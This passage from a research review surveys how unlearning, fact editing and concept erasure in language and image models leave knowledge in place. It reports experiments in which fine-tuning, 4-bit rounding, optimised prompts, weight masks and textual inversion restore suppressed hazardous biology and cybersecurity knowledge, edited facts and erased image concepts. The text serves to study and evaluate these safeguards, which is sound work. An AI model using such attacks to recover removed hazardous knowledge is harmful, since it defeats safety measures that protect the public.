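Each question has three options, and the researchers kept only questions that the unlearned model got wrong, so accuracy before the attack was 0%. A model that began to guess at random would score about 33%. Gradient ascent and RMU clearly left knowledge behind. NPO's scores don't show any recovery, and neither does the column for everyday instructions, except for Qwen after gradient ascent, which reached 64%.

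To see what had changed inside the models, Yang and colleagues scored how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer:

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y|x)}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's activation and the second factor is the rate at which the answer's probability changes with it. A neuron with a positive score makes the answer more likely, and one with a negative score makes it less likely. If unlearning deleted a fact, the positive scores should shrink. They did shrink somewhat, but the negative scores grew in magnitude by more. Yang and colleagues call the neurons behind this growth "spurious unlearning neurons". With gradient difference, these were mainly in the parts of the model that control which words in a prompt influence one another, so the suppression may work by cutting the link between a person's name and the fact.

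Further evidence comes from the middle of the network, where the researchers compared the probability that each layer's activations gave to the right answer and to a random wrong one. A model without the knowledge should favour the right answer about half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, some later layers favoured it only about 20% of the time, and being wrong that consistently requires information about which answer is right.

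The neuron scores are less conclusive because they estimate the effect of a small change to one activation, which may differ from the effect of removing the neuron. But a variant of gradient difference that penalises new suppression was much more robust, with 15% accuracy after the 10% attack instead of 48%, as one would expect if suppression were the problem. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also classes most gradient-based methods as suppressing behaviour, possibly leaving the knowledge in the weights.

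If a model still has the knowledge after unlearning, relearning it should take less training than learning it for the first time. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests this on TOFU by fine-tuning unlearned models on the forget set, along with a control model that had never seen it. Models unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training regained the answers rapidly, while the control learned them more slowly. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a newer method, but its unlearning still weakens after a single pass over the forget set.

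### Biology from cybersecurity texts

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, restored a model's knowledge of one subject with texts about another, whereas the attacker in the *Erase or Hide?* experiments had facts of the right kind. They first made Zephyr-7B, an openly available chatbot model, unlearn the hazardous biology and cybersecurity in WMDP together, using a relative of RMU that adds a fixed vector to the model's activations on the forget texts. They then fine-tuned the model on five of the forget texts, all from the same subject.

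| Test questions | Original | Unlearned | After five biology texts | After five cybersecurity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.9% | 26.8% | 59.0% | 58.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 43.3% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 42.3% |

Cybersecurity texts restored more than four fifths of the accuracy the model had lost in biology. Five pages about cybersecurity cannot teach a model virology, so the biology knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning. Biology texts had a weaker effect on cybersecurity, restoring a little under half of the lost accuracy.

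These results are for a vector in a random direction. Dang and colleagues also used directions that represent a concept, such as truthfulness, and with the truthfulness vector the five biology texts restored no biology accuracy. This doesn't mean the knowledge was gone. When they estimated the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations and removed that direction from the unlearned model, biology accuracy returned to 62.8% with either the random or the truthfulness vector. An attacker would have little use for this method because it requires the original model, but it shows how little the unlearning had changed.

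It may also explain the recovery across subjects, since the unlearning pushed both subjects' activations the same way and a correction for one would largely correct the other. Removing the direction estimated from biology text also restored cybersecurity, to 41.2%. This account fits the MMLU results of Deeb and Roger, who sorted the exam questions into broad subjects, unlearned five of them, and recovered one by fine-tuning on the other four. In both studies, the text that restored a subject came from other subjects that the model had also unlearned.

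### Sentence structure and topic

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that an attacker can restore unlearned knowledge of a person more effectively with sentences about somebody else that have the same form as the unlearned ones than with other facts about that person.

They took a model that knew TOFU's invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and tested whether it could still give an author's full name when asked who was born in a certain place on a certain date. They prepared two sets of questions for fine-tuning. The first set covered other facts about the same ten authors, such as their genres and awards. The second asked for full names in the same form as the test, but for authors the model was supposed to remember. The second set was about twice as similar to the test questions as the first (0.45 against 0.23, where 1 means identical), on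 a measure based on how many characters must be changed to turn one sentence into another.

In one comparison, fine-tuning the unlearned model on questions about the same ten authors restored none of the names, even though many of those questions contain the names. Fine-tuning on questions of the same form restored 20% of the names after 11 training steps and 80% after 23. A control model that had never seen the ten authors still gave none of the names after fine-tuning on either set, so the fine-tuning data hadn't taught the answers.

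The wording of the forget set explains this. Its answers repeat phrases like "The full name of the author born in ... is", and the unlearning loss is computed on those words as well as the name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning suppressed the stock phrase more than the name. When they supplied the phrase, the model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model to use the phrase for other authors has much the same effect, because it restores the part of the answer that the model had stopped producing.

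"I don't know" training and DPO were the most fragile methods in this test. They suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but the names returned almost completely within a few steps of fine-tuning. DPO held up better than gradient ascent on the celebrity facts, so this ranking doesn't apply in general.

The evidence beyond TOFU is weaker. To test knowledge from pretraining, Yoon and colleagues made a model unlearn Harry Potter and asked it ten trivia questions. Passages about Harry had little effect on its answers, although they contained the answers to five of the questions. Questions and answers about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and other characters had a large effect, and another AI model sometimes graded the resulting answers above the original model's. Recovery alone can't explain scores higher than the original's. The original model was a text predictor without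 chatbot training, so some of the gain probably came from learning to answer questions.

One test on WMDP used sentences from a biochemistry article in the forget set, with the informative words replaced by nonsense, so that an enzyme appeared on the surface of viaducts and kayaks. About 24 steps of fine-tuning on this text brought back the article's content almost completely. But the test had only five questions, and the altered text was still partly on topic because it named the enzyme and kept much of the original wording.

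Sentence structure probably contributed to recovery in the other experiments too. The 628 facts that Deeb and Roger used for fine-tuning had the same question format as the 157 in the test. But sentence structure is less likely to explain how fine-tuning on cybersecurity pages restored biology knowledge. Both cases would be explained if fine-tuning brings knowledge back when it makes the model undo whatever the unlearning added, whether that is a suppressed phrase or a shift in the activations. In that case, a company that sells fine-tuning could not protect an unlearned model just by rejecting data on the forbidden topic.

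### When does unrelated text work?

If an attacker needs neither the forgotten facts nor the same topic, perhaps any text will do. Here the experiments disagree.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on general web pages from OpenWebText. Zephyr's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 66.3% to 14.6% after RMU, and fine-tuning brought it back to 65.7%. A Llama 3 model unlearned with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a KL retain term, went from 3.0% to 72.7%, slightly above its original score. They fine-tuned for 1,000 steps, but 100 were usually enough when they had unlearned biology as a whole.

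Part of this recovery was in the ability to answer at all. Guessing would score 25%, so the Llama model's 3.0% means it seldom chose an option. When it did, it was right 59% of the time. The knowledge had remained accessible, and fine-tuning on almost any readable text might have helped the model express it.

| Study | What the model unlearned | Unrelated text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Stickland | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity, or biology as a whole | General web pages | Almost complete recovery |
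| Yoon and colleagues | Harry Potter | Lorem Ipsum (meaningless filler text) | About as much recovery as from text about Harry Potter |
| Yang and colleagues | Facts about celebrities | 1,000 everyday instructions | Clear recovery only for Qwen after gradient ascent |
| Dang and colleagues | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 5 to 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text | No recovery |

The results for web pages and Wikipedia text conflict most sharply, because both experiments used Zephyr, the WMDP material and similar unlearning methods. The choice of text is the most likely reason. Dang and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set during unlearning, and different articles from the same collection as the unrelated text in the attack. The retain term had already trained the model to process such text as it did originally, so fine-tuning on more of it would have little to correct. Doshi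 and Stickland also used Wikipedia text as the retain set, but their attack used a wider range of writing, some of which was probably closer to the forgotten subjects. Trying both kinds of text on the same model would settle the matter, but neither group did this.

The amount of training is a less convincing explanation. Dang and colleagues trained on one sample at a time and went through the set three times, so their largest attack took 3,000 updates. That is more than the 1,000 steps of training on web pages, although each of those steps may cover several texts. The unlearning methods also differ, but only slightly.

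For some models, damage from the unlearning may explain why fine-tuning on unrelated text restores the lost knowledge. LLMU raised Zephyr's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.9 to about 30,000 on ordinary web text. Correcting such large errors by fine-tuning on web pages may also have undone the unlearning. Qwen after gradient ascent fits this pattern, since its accuracy on facts it was meant to keep had fallen from 75% to 36%, close to guessing. But RMU raised Zephyr's perplexity only to 8.5, and the model's biology knowledge still came back.

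The Lorem Ipsum result comes from Yoon and colleagues' re-examination of BLUR, a set of tests. BLUR had reported that models recover more when they are retrained on text closer in topic to what they unlearned. Yoon and colleagues noticed that BLUR's sets of text had different sizes, so some models received more training than others. When they equalised the number of training steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. However, their score measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the original model's answer, so a model that had only regained fluent writing would score higher without remembering anything about Harry Potter.

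The web-page result should count for more than the Lorem Ipsum one because accuracy on factual questions is better evidence. The failure with Wikipedia text is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone, because a handful of hazardous texts restored it in some of the same models.

### Rounding the weights

Rounding a model's weights can reverse some unlearning without any further training. Companies often do this rounding, called quantisation, so that a model takes up less memory. At 4-bit precision, each stored value can take only one of 16 levels. Rounding adds no facts, so testers don't need a control model to rule out new learning.

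*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) measures how 4-bit rounding affects models that had unlearned a set of news articles. At full precision, the models retained on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles. After rounding, the average was about 54%.

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can restore forgotten content because unlearning changes most weights too little to survive the rounding. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that even a large training update moves a typical weight in an 8-billion-parameter model by around 0.000001, while neighbouring 4-bit levels are about 0.0008 apart. Most weights therefore round to the same level as they would have without unlearning, and *QUAIL* (2026) puts the share above 99.9% for standard methods. Finer rounding preserves more of the change. *DurableUn*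 (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven methods and found that 4-bit precision restored forgotten content, while 8-bit precision did no harm.

How much returns varies widely. *QUAIL* reports recovery above 80% in some settings, while models unlearned with the gradient-based methods in *Forgetting That Sticks* regained only a little. Developers keep the changes small partly to avoid damaging the rest of the model, but this may make the removal less likely to survive rounding. Khan and Sohel found no method that combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding. *KUDA* (2026) is a partial exception. It unlearns by altering the model's internal representations, and the removal largely survived both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, though 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's general ability.

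## Does editing a fact overwrite the old one?

Editing a fact usually doesn't overwrite the old one, at least with the best-known methods, even though the editor specifies a replacement answer. Researchers have found several ways to make an edited model return to its original answer, including for facts they did not use when developing the method. Fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose also often removes edits, but the model then often gives an answer that is neither the original nor the edited one, so losing an edit doesn't necessarily mean recovering the original fact.

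### From the altered layer to the answer

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) explain what they think happens inside an edited model, using the example of a ROME edit that makes the model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium".

The model turns each word of the prompt into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP. Attention moves information between words, so the last word's vector can include what the model has computed about Marie Curie. The MLP processes each word's vector separately and contains the matrices that ROME and MEMIT treat as lookup tables. Both parts add their output for each word to that word's vector, and the model predicts the next word from the last word's vector after the final layer.

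ROME changes one MLP matrix in one layer. Given the vector for Curie's name, the edited matrix returns a vector that favours krypton. This is an overwrite in a narrow sense, since that matrix no longer gives its old output for her. But models seem to store facts redundantly, and when researchers disable one layer, later layers often make up for the loss, so it is puzzling that editing a single layer is enough to change the model's answer.

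Holmov and colleagues think the edit works because the new signal is so strong. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer normally adds about 0.13 to the score of the right answer. After a ROME edit, it adds 4.55 to the score of the new answer, 35 times as much. Attention in the later layers then passes on much more of this signal than usual, while the later MLPs behave much as they did before. The edited model gives its new answers an average probability of 0.87, whereas the original model gave its own answers only 0.045. On this account, the model can still retrieve radium, but the signal for krypton is much stronger. In Llama 3.2, the signal grows only modestly at the edited layer and increases sharply later, in the attention at layers 19 to 21.

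These measurements use the logit lens, which converts the output of one part of the model directly into scores for words. It shows which answer each part supports but not what the model would do without that part, so Holmov and colleagues also intervened on the model.

### One mask for thousands of edits

They built a mask that sets some of the weights in the edited matrix to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits, swapping in the edited matrix for each. The training loss favoured masks that made the original answer likelier than the new one, changed few weights and kept the model's other predictions close to the original model's. They then tested the mask on 1,700 edits to other facts, because a mask trained on some edits would not help with others if each edit depended on different weights.

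| Editing method | Model | Weights set to zero | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Original top answer restored (unseen edits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen 2.5 | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
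| MEMIT | Qwen 2.5 | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the original answer becomes more likely than the new one, even if the model's top answer is neither of these. The last column uses a stricter test, in which the model's top answer must match the original model's. The MEMIT results are striking because MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers and the mask covers only one.

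The training edits did not include the test facts, so the mask could not have memorised their answers. But all the facts were of the same ten kinds, so it could have learned which answers are typical. Holmov and colleagues therefore tried the ROME mask on ten other kinds of fact, and it reversed 77% of the edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama 3.2. A model that had lost both the original and the edited answer might still favour the original about half the time, so 59% is weak evidence that the original facts survived, but 77% is harder to explain otherwise.

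The mask doesn't simply delete the edit. Only 18% of the weights it removes are among those that ROME changed most, and in GPT-2 XL the average change at the masked positions is about a tenth of the overall average. Setting the most-changed weights to zero also reverses edits, but reversing more than 90% of the edits requires zeroing about 30% of the weights. With the trained mask in place, the surge in later attention disappears while the later MLPs hardly change, as expected under the drowning-out account. The mask also repairs some of the damage from editing. ROME raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7.

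Holmov and colleagues also applied the mask while ROME was making its edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME depends on these weights and has no other way to make the edits. That is a little strong, since more than a third of the edits still worked. A comparison with a random mask of the same size would also help, because disabling any tenth of a layer might hinder editing.

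None of this shows where the model stores the radium answer. It could come from other layers that the edit never touched, or from old information left in the edited matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the matrix may still hold some of that information. The researchers split the edited matrix into components, ordered from largest to smallest, and discarded the first few, where the edit seemed to be concentrated. Using the remaining components, they could retrieve original answers. But the model's other layers were still active, so they may have contributed.

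### Recovery through the prompt

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEdit, which Holmov and colleagues did not. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that the retained facts barely use. A mask of the same kind as Holmov and colleagues' restored the original top answer for 71% to 78% of held-out facts, depending on the model. So AlphaEdit's constraint protects other facts but doesn't ensure that the original fact is gone.

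They then recovered old answers without changing any weights. They used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix of 16 vectors that goes in front of a question, and tested it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top answer matched the original model's for 80.07% of the test facts. Prefixes trained on one method's edits also worked on another's. The vectors don't correspond to words, so nobody could type them into a chatbot, but a version made of ordinary text still recovered 49%. A person needs access to the model's weights to find that text, but not to use it.

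Optimised prompts can supply the answers themselves, as the experiments on WMDP showed. That is unlikely here because the prefix had to work on facts outside its training set. But the prefix also raised the average share of correct answers in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, so it seems to help models recall facts in general. It weakened the signal from MEMIT's edits by 64% to 87%, but by a similar amount whether or not it recovered the original fact. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering the old answer does not prove that the original memory is intact.

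An ordinary sentence in the prompt is sometimes enough to bring back the old fact. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a Llama 3 8B model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president. It gave the new answer when asked directly, but went back to Biden if the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They call this superficial editing. They tested three kinds of added context: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing the old fact. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer.

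| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 72.53% | 68.18% | 34.52% |
| PMET | 70.33% | 66.67% | 39.29% |
| ROME | 54.95% | 61.74% | 38.37% |
| MEMIT | 52.75% | 40.15% | 37.21% |
| MEND | 35.16% | 34.47% | 33.73% |

Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already made a ROME, MEMIT or MEND edit revert, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in general. They didn't use AlphaEdit or PMET to select the prompts, yet both methods did worse than the other three with the Wikipedia summary and with the repetition. With the question, the differences were small, and AlphaEdit did slightly better than ROME and MEMIT.

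A bigger problem is that every context contains the old answer. Even a model that had completely lost the original fact could read "Joe Biden" in the prompt and repeat it. Xie and colleagues found that some attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) bring the old answer to the end of the prompt. When they switched off the most prominent ones in a ROME-edited Llama 3 8B, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%. But those heads might be copying the answer from the context instead of retrieving it from the weights. The study therefore shows that text contradicting an edit can easily override it, but as evidence that the original fact survives, it is weaker than the mask.

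Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, also found a gap between the answers an edited model gives to open questions and the answers it picks when given two options. They corrected real mistakes in Llama 3 8B, such as its answer that Aubert discovered the asteroid 14 Irene (John Russell Hind did). They then had it choose between its old answer and the correct one. Before editing, it chose the correct answer 33.7% of the time. After editing with RLEdit, a newer method, it answered 72.5% of open questions correctly but chose the correct answer only 41.9% of the time. With UltraEdit, another newer method, the figures were 58.5% and 37.3%.

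AlphaEdit did much better. The edited model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, more often than the unedited model, so the edits did more than teach it to repeat a phrase. But when Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the old answer, the rate fell to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0% with the same kind of passage.

### Edits that wear away

All these experiments were designed to bring the old answer back. But developers may also fine-tune an edited model for ordinary reasons, such as improving its reasoning. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the edits in 254 configurations, which varied the model, the editing method, the number of edits and the type of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data were mainly commonsense reasoning questions unrelated to the edits.

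Fine-tuning made most edits less reliable. In one of the sharpest falls, AlphaEdit's success rate on 1,000 edits to Llama 2 dropped from 93.23% to 50.45% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The main comparison had four exceptions. In one, MEMIT's success rate on 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL rose by 3.37 percentage points after full fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can interfere with one another, so removing one lets another work. An edit meant to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux produced "United States" at first, and "English" only after fine-tuning.

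Fine-tuning damaged AlphaEdit's edits more than MEMIT's. With 100 edits on Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered MEMIT's success rate by 9.73 points and AlphaEdit's by 35.37. Cheng and colleagues suspect the cause is the constraint that makes AlphaEdit attractive, which is that it stores edits in directions ordinary text barely uses. Fine-tuning on ordinary text can therefore change those directions without raising the loss. This explanation is incomplete, because training on text that barely uses those directions should also barely change them.

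Changes in the rest of the model may matter more. When Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers and trained only the others, the success rate for 100 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2 still fell from 96% to 72%. The edited matrix hadn't changed, but training could have altered the vectors reaching it from earlier layers or the way later layers used its output. They also report that training all the layers did less damage, but that comparison is doubtful because their main results for Llama 2 show much larger losses when they trained every layer.

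Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, had more success with freezing. They edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, and the edits survived about as well as facts from pretraining. The two results are compatible if changes to layers before the edited one do much of the harm, since Wen and Zhang froze those layers too. Freezing so many layers leaves the model fewer with which to learn the new task.

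Facts from pretraining are generally much more durable than edited ones. After fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on questions and answers, Wen and Zhang found that 37.4% of ROME's edits remained, compared with 82.4% of the pretrained facts they checked. In their GPT-2 XL experiments, editing caused most of the loss of pretrained facts, and fine-tuning caused little more. The fine-tuning data was unlikely to contradict the edits directly, because Wen and Zhang had removed texts that contained keywords from the facts. They suggest that pretrained facts last because these appeared in many wordings during training and are stored across many layers, whereas ROME inserts a fact in one layer using one wording.

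### Decay and reversal

When fine-tuning removes an edit, the old fact sometimes returns, but not always. Cheng and colleagues edited a model to associate the television programme *Savdhaan India* with Poland, and after fine-tuning it output India again. Another edit moved the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model output London. They observe that models often output a common word of the same kind, while edits to common words such as "English" or "piano" tend to last. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

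Wen and Zhang tracked one such edit through further training. GPT-2 XL originally named Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, with a probability of 0.258. A ROME edit changed the answer to Apple, with a probability of 0.992. After two passes of training on unrelated web text, Microsoft was still outside the top three answers, which were Intel (0.247), Nokia (0.147) and Google (0.08). On average across 50 edits, the new answer also faded quickly, related answers replaced it, and the original stayed unlikely.

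An edit can fail by decay, when the model stops giving the new answer, or by reversal, when it goes back to the old one. Decay shows that the addition was fragile, while reversal shows that the original survived, provided the prompt or training data did not supply the old answer. Unlearning tests usually score the old answer, so they measure reversal directly, but editing tests usually score the new one. A drop in an editing score is therefore not comparable to a rise in accuracy after unlearning.

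The results also depend on how an experiment counts success. AlphaEdit's fall to 50.45% comes from a test that requires the model to produce the new answer, so it doesn't show what the model said instead. Another popular test, CounterFact, checks only whether the new answer is more likely than the old one. On CounterFact, Llama 2 favoured the new answer in 20% of cases before editing and 96% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. When Cheng and colleagues then trained only the edited layers, this fell to 66%. The old answer had become more likely than the new one in some cases, but the model was still far from the original 20%. A model with no preference would score about 50%, so the edit fading could by itself explain much of the fall.

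Wen and Zhang interpret the absence of the original answer as a sign that ROME erases facts well. This conflicts with the mask study, which used the same editing method and one of the same models. The mask results should count for more, because it is hard to see how a mask could restore thousands of unseen facts if the model no longer had them. An original answer that stays hidden after fine-tuning on unrelated text may still be in the model and need a different kind of disturbance to bring it back.

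The two findings can also both be right about what the model does. Fine-tuning might make the edit's strong signal less specific, so that it no longer points to Apple in particular but still points to technology companies and suppresses the original answer, Microsoft. The mask removes the signal, so the model gives the original answer again. Applying the mask to a model whose answer has already changed from Apple to Intel would test this explanation. If Microsoft returned, the old fact would have survived both the edit and the later fine-tuning.

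Even an edit that lasts may not have replaced the old fact. MALMEN, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes, was the most durable method that Wen and Zhang tried on Llama 3 8B. After fine-tuning, 81.5% of its edits remained, compared with 81.7% of pretrained facts. Holmov and colleagues left methods of this type out of the mask experiments because they take a lot of compute to train, so the old facts might still be in the model after these more durable edits.

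## What remains of a concept after it is erased?

UCE and ESD, two of the most widely tested erasure methods, leave most of the concept in the model. After churches are erased from Stable Diffusion, it seldom draws one when the prompt asks for it. But inputs other than the usual word can still make it draw one, and a few minutes of fine-tuning can restore its ability to draw churches on request. Harsher methods remove more of the concept but also do more damage to the model's other abilities.

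### How a prompt becomes a picture

Stable Diffusion's text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, looks up a vector for each token in a table, and combines these vectors into a representation of the whole prompt. A network called the U-Net receives this representation through its cross-attention layers and turns random noise into a picture over about 50 steps. Developers train the U-Net to predict the noise they add to captioned pictures, so it learns both what pictures look like and which captions go with them.

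To make the picture match the prompt more closely, the software usually predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image and $w$, which is above 1, is the strength of the guidance. The effect is roughly to draw a picture $x$ with a probability proportional to

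$$p(x)\; p(c|x)^w$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing $x$ without any prompt and $p(c|x)$ measures how well the prompt fits it.

### Two ways to stop drawing churches

Erasure could act on either factor. It could lower $p(x)$ for all pictures of churches, so that the model is unlikely to draw one whatever the input. Or it could change only $p(c|x)$, so that the word "church" no longer leads to churches but the model can still draw them. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance.

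An ordinary prompt can't show whether a concept is gone or the model has only stopped responding to its name. A diffusion model draws something coherent even for a random string of letters, so a landscape in place of a church may only mean that the word "church" no longer prompts the model to draw one. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for other ways to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate ten objects and three artistic styles that they had erased from it.

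The study compared seven erasure methods, including UCE and two versions of ESD. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, while ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting pictures of the concept. Task Vector trains a model to draw the concept more often and then applies the opposite change to the weights. RECE repeats a UCE-style edit on inputs that still produce the concept. STEREO searches for prompts that evade the erasure and trains against them.

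The tests left the erased models' weights unchanged. In textual inversion, the researchers searched for an input vector that would act as a new word for the concept. In another test, they searched automatically for a text prompt that brought the concept back. In a third, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the picture. Finally, they added extra noise after every step, so that the process explored more widely, and kept the picture closest to the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept, and the last column gives its accuracy on concepts that had not been erased.

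| Method | Ordinary prompt | New word | Searched prompt | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
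| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE and both versions of ESD fit the avoidance account, and gradient ascent fits the destruction account. Results for the other three methods are mixed. RECE resists prompts found by search but not new words. STEREO resists both, but it completed the erased concept in about a fifth of the half-finished pictures. Task Vector does well throughout the table, but when Lu and colleagues masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the model filled in the gap recognisably.

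Some of these tests supply information about the concept. After ten steps, a picture by the original model may contain the outline of a church. Textual inversion learns from sample pictures, and people also use it to teach image models new subjects, so a new word might describe a church by combining features of other buildings. The extra-noise test is better evidence because it supplies no pictures, although choosing the best of several attempts raises the score. Much of its effect may come from ordinary randomness, since a standard sampler, which adds a normal amount of noise, produced the concept 18.3% of the time with UCE. The low scores for ordinary prompts therefore depend partly on using a sampler that adds no noise.

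Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the erased concept. If the concept is gone but the guidance still works, the model should settle on the nearest thing it can generate, whereas the replacements should vary more if the guidance is gone. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to converge on one replacement, while ESD's images varied more. Lu and colleagues note that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements, so this test is less decisive.

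Gradient ascent and STEREO resist most attacks, but they also damage the model's ability to draw other concepts. The classifier recognised only about 52% of their pictures of those concepts, compared with 75% for UCE (last column of the table). General damage can't fully explain gradient ascent's resistance, because the model still produced recognisable pictures of most other concepts but almost never of the erased one. Seven methods are too few to establish whether a concept could be removed this thoroughly without the damage.

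*VisualErase* (2026) cites a newer attack, TINA+, that recovers erased concepts without using any text. This also suggests that some methods break only the link from words to the concept. However, the attack works backwards from pictures, which may carry information about the concept.

### Training a concept back in

Liu and Zhang tested whether fine-tuning could reverse UCE and ESD. They erased ten objects, such as churches and French horns, and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to restore them in two ways. They used DreamBooth to train the edited model for 500 steps on a few pictures of the concept. They also trained it with ESD's loss, with the guidance reversed, for about 200 steps and without any pictures. They report no control model. The table gives a classifier's average accuracy on the ten objects.

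| Stage | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After reversed guidance | 76.7% | 48.8% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |

Each attack took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. UCE's average recognition rate after erasure is relatively high mainly because it barely erased golf balls, which the classifier still recognised 68.5% of the time.

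DreamBooth is designed to teach a model something new, so these results don't show how much of the concept had survived. Liu and Zhang measured how closely the pictures matched a description of each style. ESD reduced Caravaggio's score from 0.226 to 0.099, and DreamBooth then raised it to 0.971, more than four times the original model's score, which recovery alone can't explain. A control model that had never seen Caravaggio's paintings would show how much of the increase came from new learning.

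Reversed guidance seems to avoid the problem because it needs no pictures. It trains the erased model to match the target

$$\epsilon(x_t, c^*) + \gamma\left[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

where $c$ is "a photo of a church", $c^*$ is something more general, such as "a photo of a building", and $\gamma$ sets the strength. But it matters which model computes the target. Liu and Zhang write of signals within the erased model, while their notation suggests the original one. The original is more likely for ESD, because ESD trains the difference in brackets to point away from churches, and reinforcing that difference would not bring them back. If so, the attack copies the concept from the original model, and it too may be teaching the erased model something new.

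*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports an even shorter attack, which trains the erased model for 100 steps on one Van Gogh-style picture at a time. Afterwards, a classifier found the style in more than 80% of the pictures from models erased by ESD, UCE and two other methods, but in only 27.5% of those from a model erased by AdvUnlearn, which trains against attacks. So 100 steps don't teach the style to every model. However, AdvUnlearn isn't a proper control, because it changes the text encoder and the attack trained only the U-Net. The altered encoder may still have been scrambling the prompts.

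### Concepts that return by accident

Better evidence that concepts survive comes from fine-tuning on pictures that don't show them. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. They did the same with cars, ships and birds. They call the return of an erased concept after such fine-tuning "concept resurgence". The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the erased celebrity or object when prompted for it.

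| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
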